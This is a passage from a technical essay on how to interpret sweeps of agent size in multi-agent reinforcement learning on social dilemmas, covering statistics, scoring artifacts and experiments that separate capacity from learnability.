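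With such changes, great depth can help. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) trained very deep agents to reach goals without a hand-designed reward. Their performance improved with depth, but only with residual connections, layer normalisation and the smooth activation function swish (also called SiLU) together. Without normalisation the deep agents did much worse, and with ReLU they gained much less from extra layers. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a further technique, which rescales the weights to a fixed length after every update. Adding it to the deep agents let them learn from less experience.

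These experiments involved single agents, and many of the networks were far larger than those in the social-dilemma sweeps. Networks with one hidden layer of 16 to 128 units may not have such training problems. But if cooperation falls when an experimenter adds layers without normalisation or residual connections, poor training is a more obvious explanation than a strategic effect of depth.

### When the co-player is learning too

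A network that learns the Game of Life faster reaches the same solution sooner, but faster learning in a social dilemma can lead to a different solution, because the co-player learns partly from the agent's behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, in which learners defected when they all had the same learning rate but came to cooperate when the rates differed.

If width speeds up learning, it could have a similar effect. In an invented example, a co-player starts out reciprocating but unlearns this after 600 updates. An agent that needs 300 updates to learn to cooperate gets there in time:

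| Who learns four times as fast | Co-player stops reciprocating after | Agent needs | Agent learns to cooperate in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 600 updates | 300 updates | Yes |
| Co-player only | 150 updates | 300 updates | No |
| Both | 150 updates | 75 updates | Yes |

Only relative learning speed matters here, so a sweep that pairs agents of different sizes could change the outcome simply by making one of them learn faster. Speed should matter less in self-play, where both agents are the same size. It could still have an effect, because the number of training rounds and the schedule for reducing exploration usually stay fixed. A wide agent may settle on a strategy while it and its co-player are still making many random moves, whereas a narrow agent may settle only after most of these moves have stopped. The wide agent would then have learned against a more random co-player than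 the narrow agent did.

Width can also alter exploration directly. Under softmax exploration, an agent picks its lower-rated move more often when its estimates for the two moves are close. If the initial output weights come from the same distribution at every width, the typical gap between the estimates grows with the square root of the number of units. Going from 32 units to 512 would widen a gap from 0.5 to 2. At a temperature of 1 (higher temperatures make the choice more random), the narrow agent would start by picking its lower-rated move 38% of the time and the wide agent 12%. Scaling down the initial weights to offset the effect of width removes this initial difference, though the gaps may still grow at different speeds during training.

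How much agents explore can have a large effect on cooperation. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by the same Q-network with 96 hidden units. Each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Averaged over 30 seeds, cooperation fell steadily as exploration during training increased, even though Weng and Lee measured it after training, with learning switched off and the same low temperature in every condition.

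They describe the failure as representational, because the network's internal activity no longer separated cooperation clearly from defection. The network had enough capacity. It received only the last moves of the agent and its four neighbours, which gives 32 possible inputs, and by the construction described earlier, 31 hidden units are enough to represent any estimates for all of them. Agents also cooperated more reliably when their input included both the current temperature and the progress of training, which suggests that the failure was partly due to missing information about how far training had progressed.

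Weng and Lee also tried ten separate networks, each shared by 90 agents. Cooperation then declined less consistently as exploration increased, but it started much lower. More exploration also brought the estimated values of cooperation and defection closer together. At the test temperature of 0.1, an agent picks its lower-rated move 27% of the time if the gap between the two values is 0.1 and 45% of the time if it is 0.02, so some of the measured change in cooperation may reflect more random choices rather than a new preference for defection. The idea that width could affect cooperation by changing how much agents explore remains an inference, because every network in the study had 96 units per hidden layer.

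## What flat and threshold-shaped curves show

A capacity sweep usually ends in a plot of cooperation against agent size. The plot alone cannot show how much capacity reciprocity needs. A reader who concludes from a flat curve that the smallest agent has enough, or from a jump that reciprocity needs an agent of that size, is relying on assumptions that the plot cannot confirm.

### The assumptions behind a flat curve

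Five assumptions would together make the curve rise:

| Assumption | What a flat curve can mean if it is false |
|---|---|
| The sizes range from too small to large enough for reciprocity | Every agent has enough capacity, or none does |
| Larger agents use their extra capacity | Agents of all sizes play the same simple strategy |
| Training works well at every size | Agents fail to learn a strategy that they can represent |
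| The measure detects reciprocity | Reciprocity changes with size but the measure stays the same |
| The payoffs and co-players reward reciprocity | Another strategy is at least as good for agents of every size |

If all five assumptions were true, the smallest agents would be unable to reciprocate, the largest would reciprocate, and the measure would detect the difference. A flat curve therefore means that at least one assumption is false. It shows that even the smallest agent had enough capacity, contrary to the first assumption, only if the other four hold.

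The first assumption often fails in matrix games because the smallest agent is already larger than necessary. Tit-for-tat needs one weight and win-stay, lose-shift needs two hidden ReLU units, so a sweep from 16 to 128 hidden units starts at eight times the number win-stay, lose-shift needs. In games with pixel input, even the largest network may instead be too small to recognise a defection.

Extra capacity may also go unused, as in the recurrent agents of Tessera and colleagues that settled on fixed action patterns.

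Poor training can hide a benefit of size. Suppose that doubling the width would raise the share of runs that end in reciprocity from 40% to 60%, but the experimenter keeps a learning rate tuned for the narrower network, which lowers the wider network's share by 20 percentage points. The two effects cancel, so the curve is flat.

The measure can also hide a benefit. If small agents always cooperate and large ones play tit-for-tat, the cooperation rate in self-play is the same for both, and only a measure such as contingency would show the difference.

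The last assumption is the easiest to check before training. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, tit-for-tat is not stable, whatever the agent's size. Reciprocity also brings no benefit if the only co-player always defects.

### The level of a flat curve

If agents of every size defect, they may all have been large enough to reciprocate but failed to learn to do so. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners needed only two adjustable numbers to represent tit-for-tat, yet they all defected when their learning rates were identical. Even if many larger agents had also defected, two numbers could still have been enough, and a single agent of that size that learned to reciprocate would have proved it.

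If agents of every size cooperate fully, the game may not require reciprocity. Waltman and Kaymak's Q-learners cooperated without any memory of past rounds. An agent trained against tit-for-tat can also do as well by always cooperating as by reciprocating.

A flat curve at 50% cooperation is harder to interpret. Two tit-for-tat players that occasionally make errors cooperate about half the time, and so do two agents that choose at random. A set of runs in which half the agents always cooperate and half always defect also averages 50%. The curve could therefore stay flat even if smaller agents chose at random and larger ones played tit-for-tat.

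### What ten seeds can rule out

Many sweeps use five or ten seeds per size, where a seed is one training run with its own random initial weights and random choices. If a run succeeds with probability p, all n runs fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting (1 − p)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p = 26%, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate after ten failures in ten runs. An agent that learns to reciprocate in a quarter of its runs could therefore fail in all ten and look incapable of it.

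| Seeds, all failures | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 79% |
| 10 | 26% | 62% |
| 20 | 14% | 38% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.8% |

The 4.7% rate comes from the smallest Game of Life network, which had enough capacity for the task but learned it in only 3 of 64 runs. At that rate, all ten seeds would fail in 62% of ten-seed experiments. When Springer and Kenyon changed the training boards, the network's success rate rose to 14%, but all ten seeds would still fail 22% of the time.

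More seeds lower the upper bound on the success rate but never bring it to zero. After 1,000 failures, a success rate of 0.3% would still be compatible with the data. Failed runs can show that success is rare under one training procedure, but showing that a network lacks the capacity requires a proof, like the four inequalities for win-stay, lose-shift.

Small samples also make it hard to detect a difference between agents of two sizes. Suppose none of ten small agents and four of ten large ones learn to reciprocate. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.087, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. If five of the large agents learned to reciprocate, the p-value would be 0.033.

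The sample size is the number of independent training runs. Playing a trained agent for another million rounds measures that agent more precisely but doesn't show what agents trained with other seeds would have learned. A population of 900 agents that learn together also counts as one run, because the agents affect one another.

### Testing whether two sizes are equivalent

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be large. Suppose that ten narrow agents cooperate in 55% of moves on average and ten wide agents in 60%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between runs of the same size. The 90% confidence interval for the benefit of width runs from −18 to +28 points, so the data are compatible with no effect but also with a large gain.

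An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The experimenter chooses a margin, say 10 points, and then tests two hypotheses, that the wide agents cooperate at least 10 points more than the narrow ones and that they cooperate at least 10 points less. If the experimenter can reject both at the 5% level, the two sizes are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −10 and +10, which it does not in this example.

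Passing an equivalence test takes many runs. If width truly made no difference and the standard deviation were 30 points, the experimenter would need about 155 seeds per size for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points. If half the runs ended in full cooperation and half in full defection, the standard deviation would be 50 points and the experimenter would need about 430 seeds per size. A margin of 20 points would cut both numbers to about a quarter. The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because any two sizes are equivalent if the margin is wide enough.

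Agents can cooperate at the same rate but differ in how much they reciprocate. If small agents always cooperate and large ones play tit-for-tat, both will cooperate in every round of self-play, so their cooperation rates will pass an equivalence test at any margin.

### A step made of successes and failures

An average cooperation rate of 0.5 can mean that agents cooperate in every round in half the runs and never cooperate in the other half. In that case, when larger networks raise the average, it is because agents learn to cooperate in more of the runs, not because each agent becomes more cooperative.

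With one run per size, a gradual change in the success rate can look like a sharp threshold. Suppose that five sizes succeed with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A sweep with one seed per size then has a 57% chance of showing a clean step, where every size below some point fails and every size above it succeeds. Among sweeps with a clean step, 35% would place it between the second and third sizes, 35% between the third and fourth, 15% between the first and second, and 15% between the fourth and fifth.

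Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, observed this effect in networks trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They varied width and depth separately and trained 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the runs split into a high-accuracy group and a low-accuracy group. As size increased, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

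The same sweep could show a sudden jump or an almost straight line, depending on the seed. Using the same seed number at every size does not solve this, because the number produces unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

The first successes appeared at two attention heads per layer when width varied, and at three layers when depth varied. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the first successes mark the minimum capacity for the task, but they only set an upper limit on it. One success proves that a network of that size has enough capacity. A smaller network may also have enough, even if it failed in every run. After 200 failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5%. In the Game of Life, none of the 64 smallest two-step networks learned the task, although a hand-made solution of that size exists.

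Larger networks can also become more consistent without all reaching the right answer. In a second task, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On new sentences that distinguished the rules, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. Small agents in a social dilemma might similarly reciprocate some of the time, while large ones settle on either full reciprocity or constant defection. The average could then rise, fall or stay the same as size increases.

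### A step made by the score

A strict score can turn a gradual improvement into an apparent jump. Suppose that an experimenter tests whether an agent follows tit-for-tat and counts a test as passed only if all 20 responses are correct. If the agent responds correctly with probability r in each round, and errors are independent, it passes with probability r²⁰:

| Correct responses per round | Chance of 5 faultless rounds | Chance of 20 faultless rounds |
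|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When the agent's accuracy per round improves from 0.90 to 0.99, its score for 20 rounds rises from 0.12 to 0.82. Someone who saw only the 20-round scores might think the agent had gone from hardly reciprocating to reciprocating reliably, although it already responded correctly nine times out of ten before the improvement.

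Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this argument to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly in large language models. They assume, for illustration, that the error on each token (a short piece of text) falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. A token is then correct with probability exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability that all L tokens of an answer are correct is approximately

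exp(−L(N/c)^α).

The same formula shows how the threshold depends on the length of the test. If α = −1 and an agent with 16 units responds correctly in 90% of rounds, an agent needs 3 units to pass at least half of all one-round tests, 49 units for 20-round tests and 244 for 100-round tests. If the apparent threshold moves like this when only the test length changes, it comes from the scoring.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four sizes of GPT-3 model. When only completely correct answers counted, arithmetic ability seemed to appear suddenly as size increased. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers instead, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, the smaller models also scored above chance, which the original tests had been too small to detect. In a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden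 abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

They also created artificial jumps in networks that reconstruct images. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of images below a chosen error limit rose abruptly. Sweeps on social dilemmas can have the same problem, as when Liu and colleagues counted only the highest claim in the traveler's dilemma as cooperation.

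Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that sudden abilities are impossible, and they note that the best score depends on what people care about. In a repeated game, a single error can end cooperation. Two grim-trigger players that each respond correctly 99% of the time soon end up in mutual defection, so a score based on error-free play may predict how they will do better than one based on individual moves.

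A threshold can also be part of the agent rather than of the score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a hidden score z = a log s + b that rises gradually with size s, while a test records only whether z has passed some limit. A Q-learner that always picks the move with the higher estimate applies such a limit itself. In the invented example below, the estimate for cooperation minus the estimate for defection rises by 0.5 each time the width doubles:

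| Hidden units | Difference between estimates | Cooperation if the higher estimate always wins | Cooperation with softmax at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −0.75 | 0% | 32% |
| 32 | −0.25 | 0% | 44% |
| 64 | +0.25 | 100% | 56% |
| 128 | +0.75 | 100% | 68% |

The jump from 0% to 100% is real, because the co-player faces a defector in one case and a cooperator in the other. But it does not mean that the agent gained a new capacity at 64 units. Plotting the difference between the estimates alongside the cooperation rate would show that the change inside the agent was gradual.

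### Replies to the metric argument

Critics have objected to the argument's scope and its statistics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some tasks, including modular arithmetic, still show jumps when scored in other ways. It also questions the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps, which divides the total range of performance by the median step between neighbouring model sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the formula gives 8.5. Under their rule, 8.5 is too low to count as a jump, even though the largest model scores 70 points more than the next largest.

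In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that a turning point can remain even with continuous scores. They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On two sets of exam questions, the models performed no better than chance until their training loss, the average error in predicting text, fell to about 2.2. Both their accuracy and the probability they gave to the correct answer then began to improve. A third measure, the Brier score, was already improving before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

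In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined individual training runs of language models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In a task that required continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at the two largest sizes, while some smaller models never learned it.

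The jump coincided with a change in the models' attention, which determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the version from just before it, and the earlier version could then do most of the task. They also tested artificial tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew. With the longest sequences in one task, no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When they steered attention towards the correct pattern, models of the same size learned almost immediately. The jump was real, but it reflected when models learned the pattern in training, not the size at which they could represent it.

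Zhao and colleagues also found separate groups of successful and failed runs when they used continuous measures of error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of language models, reports that the choice of score explains some sudden abilities but not all, and that researchers still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in the model's internal mechanisms.

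This dispute is about whether a jump is real or an artifact of the score. Ruling out the score still leaves open the main question of a capacity sweep, which is whether the jump comes from capacity or learnability.

### Whether the threshold moves

An experimenter can separate limits of capacity from limits of learnability by changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed. If the threshold moves with the training budget, the initial weights or the learning rule, it reflects learnability. If it stays at the smallest size for which someone has constructed a solution, it probably reflects capacity.

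The example below uses win-stay, lose-shift, which needs two hidden ReLU units. The training times are invented. The two-unit network takes 400,000 rounds on average to find the strategy, and each doubling of the width halves that time. Until a network finds the strategy, it has the same chance of finding it in every round.

| Hidden units | Successful runs after 50,000 rounds | After 200,000 rounds | After 800,000 rounds |
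|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 12% | 39% | 86% |
| 4 | 22% | 63% | 98% |
| 8 | 39% | 86% | nearly 100% |
| 16 | 63% | 98% | nearly 100% |

The smallest network that succeeds in most runs has 16 units with the short training budget, 4 with the medium and 2 with the long. These thresholds show how quickly each network learns. The one-unit network fails with every budget because it cannot represent the strategy, so longer training would not remove the step between one and two units.

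The results of Du and colleagues suggest that training budgets have a similar effect in language models. Models of different sizes performed about equally well when they had the same training loss. A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one by training on more text, so the size at which an ability appears depends on how much text the experimenter uses.

Training data can move the threshold too. Zhao and colleagues randomly reset the last layers of two language models, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and retrained them on a mixture of news and exam questions, using 80 seeds per mixture in the main comparison. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, the larger model consistently learned to answer in the required format, but the smaller one failed to in some runs. When the share was above 20%, the smaller model learned the format in all 80 runs. An experimenter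 who had tried only the 10% mixture might have concluded that the format required more than 0.5 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues' counting task provides a better candidate for a capacity limit. One-layer networks of every width counted almost perfectly at the trained lengths but failed at longer ones, which suggests that one layer is not enough. But the comparison did not vary the training procedure, and nobody had proved that a one-layer network could not do the task, so the evidence for a limit is weaker here than for win-stay, lose-shift.

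A threshold that stays in place when the training budget doubles does not by itself show that smaller networks lack capacity. They may be stuck in local minima, which doubling the budget will not fix, so the threshold could stay well above the constructed minimum. The constructed minimum may also be too high if nobody has ruled out smaller solutions. Some changes meant to help training, such as a new activation function, also alter what the network can represent.

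In Ren and Zeng's experiments, the memory threshold moved with the temptation to defect. This does not show that training caused the threshold, because changing the payoffs can change which strategies are worthwhile.

### Thresholds that depend on the length of play

The length of a run can create a threshold even when the agents do not learn. Lipowski, Gontarek and Ausloos (2008), in *Statistical mechanics approach to a reinforcement learning model with memory*, studied two players who remember each other's last l moves. Each cooperates with probability

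p = 1 − exp(−bn/l),

where n is the number of remembered cooperations and b controls how strongly the player responds to them. This rule never changes during play. If both memories contain only defections, both players defect forever.

For very long memories, n/l is close to the average cooperation rate, so a steady state must satisfy p = 1 − exp(−bp). The only solution is p = 0 when b is 1 or less, but a cooperative solution also exists when b is above 1, such as p = 0.58 at b = 1.5. Lipowski and colleagues show that a true threshold between cooperation and defection exists only as the memory length goes to infinity. With any finite memory, cooperation eventually collapses because at some point both players will remember only defections.

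Longer memories delay the collapse. If each player defected independently in 42% of rounds, the probability that the last five rounds were all mutual defections would be about 1 in 6,000. For the last ten rounds, it would be about 1 in 34 million. The true probabilities are higher because each defection makes further defections more likely, but the difference explains why a run might show cooperation with a memory of ten and defection with a memory of five, even though pairs with either memory would defect in a long enough run.

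Lengthening the run moves the memory threshold even though these players learn nothing, so an experimenter who changed only the run length might wrongly attribute the shift to learnability. Experimenters therefore need to vary the training budget and the length of the test separately, for example by stopping learning after different amounts of training and giving all agents the same test.

### Falling and humped curves

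Larger agents can usually ignore their extra units or memory and play as smaller agents do, so if cooperation falls as agents grow, lack of capacity is usually not the cause. The exception is an architecture that loses old strategies as it grows, such as one that only counts the co-player's cooperative moves. The larger agents may be harder to train, or they may have learned something that makes defection more rewarding, such as how to recognise the last round. In some games, such as Gathering, the behaviour that benefits most from a larger network is itself a form of defection.

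Payoffs against fixed co-players can help separate these explanations. If the larger agents cooperate less but earn more, they have probably learned to exploit their co-players. If they cooperate less and earn less, poor training is more likely. Self-play is less informative, because two agents that learn to defect against each other can both earn less even when training works as intended.

Whether more memory looks beneficial can also depend on the co-player. In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma by Lipowski and colleagues, pairs with equally long memories earned more as their memory grew. But when a player with a memory of five met one with a memory of ten, the player with the shorter memory earned more in the long run. A sweep of memory length would therefore have favoured long memory in self-play but could have favoured short memory against a fixed partner.

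A humped curve, in which cooperation is highest at a medium size, can arise when size has two opposing effects. In an invented example, wider agents learn to cooperate more often, and runs that fail to learn never cooperate. But the widest agents also learn to defect near the end of each game.

| Hidden units | Runs that learn to cooperate | Cooperation rate in those runs | Average over all runs |
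|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| 32 | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 128 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

Every run with 128 units learned to cooperate, but a reader who saw only the average might conclude that this width made learning harder. Reporting the share of successful runs separately from their behaviour avoids this mistake.

Zhao and colleagues found the opposite combination in their counting task. As width increased, average accuracy first fell and then rose again, but accuracy among the successful runs (those above 50%) improved throughout. The average dipped only because extra width made runs less likely to succeed over part of the range.

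Using a single learning rate for all widths can also produce a hump, if that rate suits the medium network best. In that case, tuning the rate separately for each width should flatten the hump or move its peak.

A peak at a middle size may also be due to chance. If size had no effect, the highest of five averages would still fall at one of the three middle sizes 60% of the time. The highest average also tends to overstate the true rate at that size, because the experimenter picked it for being high. Training new seeds at the apparent peak and at the sizes on either side gives a fairer comparison, provided the original runs are left out.

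## Experiments that separate capacity from learnability

If a sweep finds that small agents defect and large ones reciprocate, the experimenter can keep the small architecture and change only how it gets its weights. A single small agent that reciprocates proves that the architecture has the capacity to do so, wherever its weights came from, so most of these controls are more informative when they succeed than when they fail.

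### Starting from hand-set weights

The quickest control needs no training. The experimenter loads a constructed strategy into the small network, freezes the weights and checks whether the network reciprocates against fixed co-players. Training the network from that point then shows whether the learning rule keeps the strategy.

If the strategy survives, the original agents probably defected because training never produced it. If it disappears, the experimenter can load the same strategy into the large network, with the extra units' output weights set to zero so that they change nothing at first. If both networks lose the strategy, the payoffs or the learning rule are the likely cause. If only the small network loses it, its solution is probably easier to disturb than the large network's.

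Small networks may need to start very close to a solution to learn it. Springer and Kenyon cite Nye and Saxe (2018), whose minimal networks learned parity (whether the number of ones in the input is odd) only if they started near a solution. Learning win-stay, lose-shift is essentially learning parity with two inputs.

Tit-for-tat is a poor strategy to load, because training can improve on it. With the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose tit-for-tat co-player has just punished a stray defection gets 30 points by forgiving the punishment and 29.3 by retaliating, so a good learner of any size will stop retaliating. Win-stay, lose-shift is a better choice with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, because it is then stable at any discount factor above 1/2.

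The starting values also need care. A Q-network whose hand-set outputs are +1 and −1 ranks the moves correctly, but the true value of lasting cooperation here is 30, so the first updates will be very large and may destroy the strategy. A policy-gradient agent that starts out following the strategy with probability 0.9999 almost never tries anything else, so the strategy may survive only because training has hardly tested it.

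### Imitating a larger agent

In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". The student does not have to explore, wait for delayed rewards or adapt to a changing co-player.

Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used this method on speech recognition. Their teacher was a group of nine deep networks, and the table gives error rates in recognising speech sounds:

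| Network | Parameters | Trained on the correct labels | Trained to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | about 12 million | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | about 180 million | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | about 12 million | 21.9% | not tested |

When trained on the labels alone, a network with one hidden layer seemed unable to match a network with three, even when it was made 50 times as wide. When trained by imitation, a single hidden layer of 8,000 units was enough. The imitating networks also had an additional linear layer, which speeds up training but adds no capacity. Ba and Caruana conclude that the complexity of a function is distinct from the size of network best suited to learning it.

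Imitation can also fail. *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?* (Urban, Geras and colleagues, 2016) reports that students with up to about 32 million parameters, trained to recognise images, matched their teachers only if they had several convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. Urban and colleagues point out that success would have proved that a student of that kind can match its teacher, but failure might only mean that the student was badly trained. They therefore ran an automated search for good training settings for each kind of student. The search makes it more plausible that shallow students of that size cannot match their teachers, but does not prove it.

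Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, describe a network that made errors on a task even though its memory had enough states to solve it. They replaced the memory of trained recurrent networks with units that take only three values, then trained the result to match the original. One task, tracking whether the numbers of zeros and ones in a sequence were both even, takes four memory states. The network with eight three-valued units had 6,561 possible states but reached only 96% accuracy, while one with 16 units reached 100%.

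To learn reciprocity, a student also needs to see enough examples of defection. If a tit-for-tat teacher meets defection in 1% of rounds, a student that always cooperates agrees with it 99% of the time but has a contingency of 0. Koul and colleagues had a similar problem in the video game Breakout. Their best converted network scored 423, against 773 for the original, partly because players seldom clear the first screen and the network had not learned to press the fire button afterward. The experimenter should therefore show the student all four outcomes of a round equally often and test its contingency separately from its agreement with the teacher.

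The teacher may also use a more complicated strategy than reciprocity requires. A student that fails to copy a three-round strategy might still manage tit-for-tat, so the test is worth repeating with a hand-coded tit-for-tat teacher.

### Pruning the larger network

Pruning removes weights or whole units from a trained network, which is then usually trained further. Springer and Kenyon note that researchers can often remove 90% or more of the weights with little loss of performance.

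To learn what the small architecture can represent, the experimenter has to remove whole units from the larger network. Dasgupta and Musolesi's playing network has 128 hidden units and 642 parameters. Cutting it down to two hidden units leaves 12 parameters and the same architecture as a two-unit network built from scratch. Removing single weights until 12 remain may leave those 12 spread over more than two units. The network would then have as few parameters as the small one but be wired differently, so its success would not show what the small one can represent.

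There are three ways to retrain the pruned network:

| Starting weights after pruning | What success would show |
|---|---|
| The trained values | The small architecture has the capacity |
| The values before training | It can also learn from this particular start |
| New random values | It can learn from an ordinary start |

If the pruned network reciprocates from its trained values but rarely learns to do so from new random ones, the problem is learnability. If it fails in all three cases, the result is inconclusive, because the pruning may have removed the wrong units.

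### Training against fixed co-players

When the co-player is fixed, the learning problem doesn't change during training. If a small agent learns to reciprocate with fixed co-players but defects in self-play, it has enough capacity to reciprocate, and the changing co-player probably prevents it from learning to do so in self-play.

Always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat, so the experimenter has to mix in a player that always defects to make reciprocity worthwhile. Suppose that three quarters of the games are against tit-for-tat and one quarter against always-defect, and that nothing tells the agent which it faces. Each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so games last ten rounds on average. With the usual payoffs, the expected points per game are:

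| Agent's strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect | Average over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 13.0 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 30 | 4.7 | 23.7 |
| Tit-for-tat or grim trigger | 30 | 9 | 24.75 |

An agent without memory can average at most 22.5 points, even if it randomises, so a higher expected score proves that the agent responds to the past. No strategy can average more than 24.75. An agent that opens with cooperation can get at most 30 points against one co-player and 9 against the other. An agent that opens with defection can get at most 29.3 and 10, which average 24.5.

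The proportions of the two co-players matter because, with equal numbers of each, opening with defection would score slightly higher (19.65 points versus 19.5). Agents might then learn to defect in the first round and cooperate from then on with anyone who cooperated in that round.

The cooperation rate would be misleading here because it falls as reciprocity appears. The best memoryless agent cooperates in every round, while a tit-for-tat agent cooperates in about 78% of rounds because it stops cooperating with the defector.

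Success against fixed co-players does not show that two learners would learn to cooperate with each other, because an agent that has learned best replies may be open to extortion, as in the experiments of Weis and colleagues.

### Tuning each size and training for longer

Each agent size should get its own search over learning rates and exploration settings, with the same number of trials. If the small agent then learns to reciprocate, it has enough capacity to do so, and the earlier comparison used training settings that suited it poorly.

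The best learning rate can vary widely even when the network stays the same. Weis and colleagues used the same recurrent architecture at every stage of their actor-critic experiments but selected learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005. Tessera and colleagues tuned recurrent and feed-forward agents separately on simulated robots. The recurrent agents' rate was ten times the feed-forward agents' on Ant (0.003 and 0.0003) but about a fifth of it on Half-Cheetah (0.00021 and 0.001). A correction based on width alone would not have accounted for these differences.

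Using the same seeds to choose the best setting and estimate its success rate tends to overstate that rate. If three learning rates each have a true success rate of 30% and are each run with 20 seeds, the best of the three will succeed in about 39% of its runs on average. The experimenter should therefore choose a learning rate with one set of seeds and estimate its success rate with another.

Training should continue until the share of successful runs levels off, for example until two successive doublings of training time change it by less than 5 percentage points. Even then, failure to cooperate does not show that the agents lack the capacity for it. Exploration should also be turned off during the final test, or agents that explore more will appear less reliable.

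### Limiting memory to a set number of bits

An experimenter can vary memory directly by keeping the network wide and restricting only what it carries from one round to the next. A wide network should be easier to train, and the restriction sets how much of the past can affect the next move. With k bits of memory, the agent can distinguish 2ᵏ states.

The memory has to consist of discrete bits, because a single ordinary recurrent unit can store far more than one bit. The network must also choose its move from those bits alone, because if it receives the last round as input when it chooses, it can play tit-for-tat with no memory. The wide network should therefore receive the last round only when it updates the bits.

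With this arrangement, one bit is enough for tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift, because each needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Tit-for-two-tats needs three states, so it takes two bits.

Rounding a number to 0 or 1 blocks the gradient, just as the sign function does. The usual remedy is the "straight-through" estimator, which uses the rounded value when the network plays but ignores the rounding when calculating the gradient. This worked for Koul and colleagues when they converted trained networks, but they could not train good agents with discrete memory from scratch on Atari games. They therefore trained an ordinary recurrent network, inserted the discrete units and, where necessary, trained the modified network further to match the original's move probabilities. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*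 (2020) describes the same method.

Alternatively, the agent can write its memory by choosing extra actions, as in Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling's *Learning Policies with External Memory* (1999). If it sets all k of its bits at once, it has 2ᵏ possible writes for each move. With two moves, it has 4 combined actions for one bit and 32 for four bits. If each action changes only one bit, there are fewer actions, but updating the memory can take several steps.

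Agents may struggle to learn to use a memory even when it is large enough. In *The Act of Remembering* by Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), agents had to press a button to switch off a downward force before walking to a reward. They could not see whether the force was on, so they needed one bit of memory to keep track of it. Neither Q-learning nor a standard actor-critic method learned to use that bit consistently. One problem was that an agent could record that the force was off without having pressed the button.

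A simpler task shows how such false records mislead the learner. The agent must take actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1, and its memory can hold one earlier action. When it follows the correct plan and has action 2 in memory, one action remains. If it instead starts with action 2 and saves it, it reaches the same memory state, so Q-learning values this start as though success were one action away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 for the wrong start and 0.81 for the right one, although the wrong start earns nothing. Q-learning therefore kept abandoning the correct plan.

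When Toro Icarte and colleagues gave agents in the button task a larger memory, training improved, even though the smaller memory could already hold what the task required. Estimating values from 20 steps of real rewards instead of five also helped. Agents with more bits of memory could therefore cooperate more because the extra bits make cooperation easier to learn, even if the network's width is fixed.

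### Erasing, shuffling and replacing the memory

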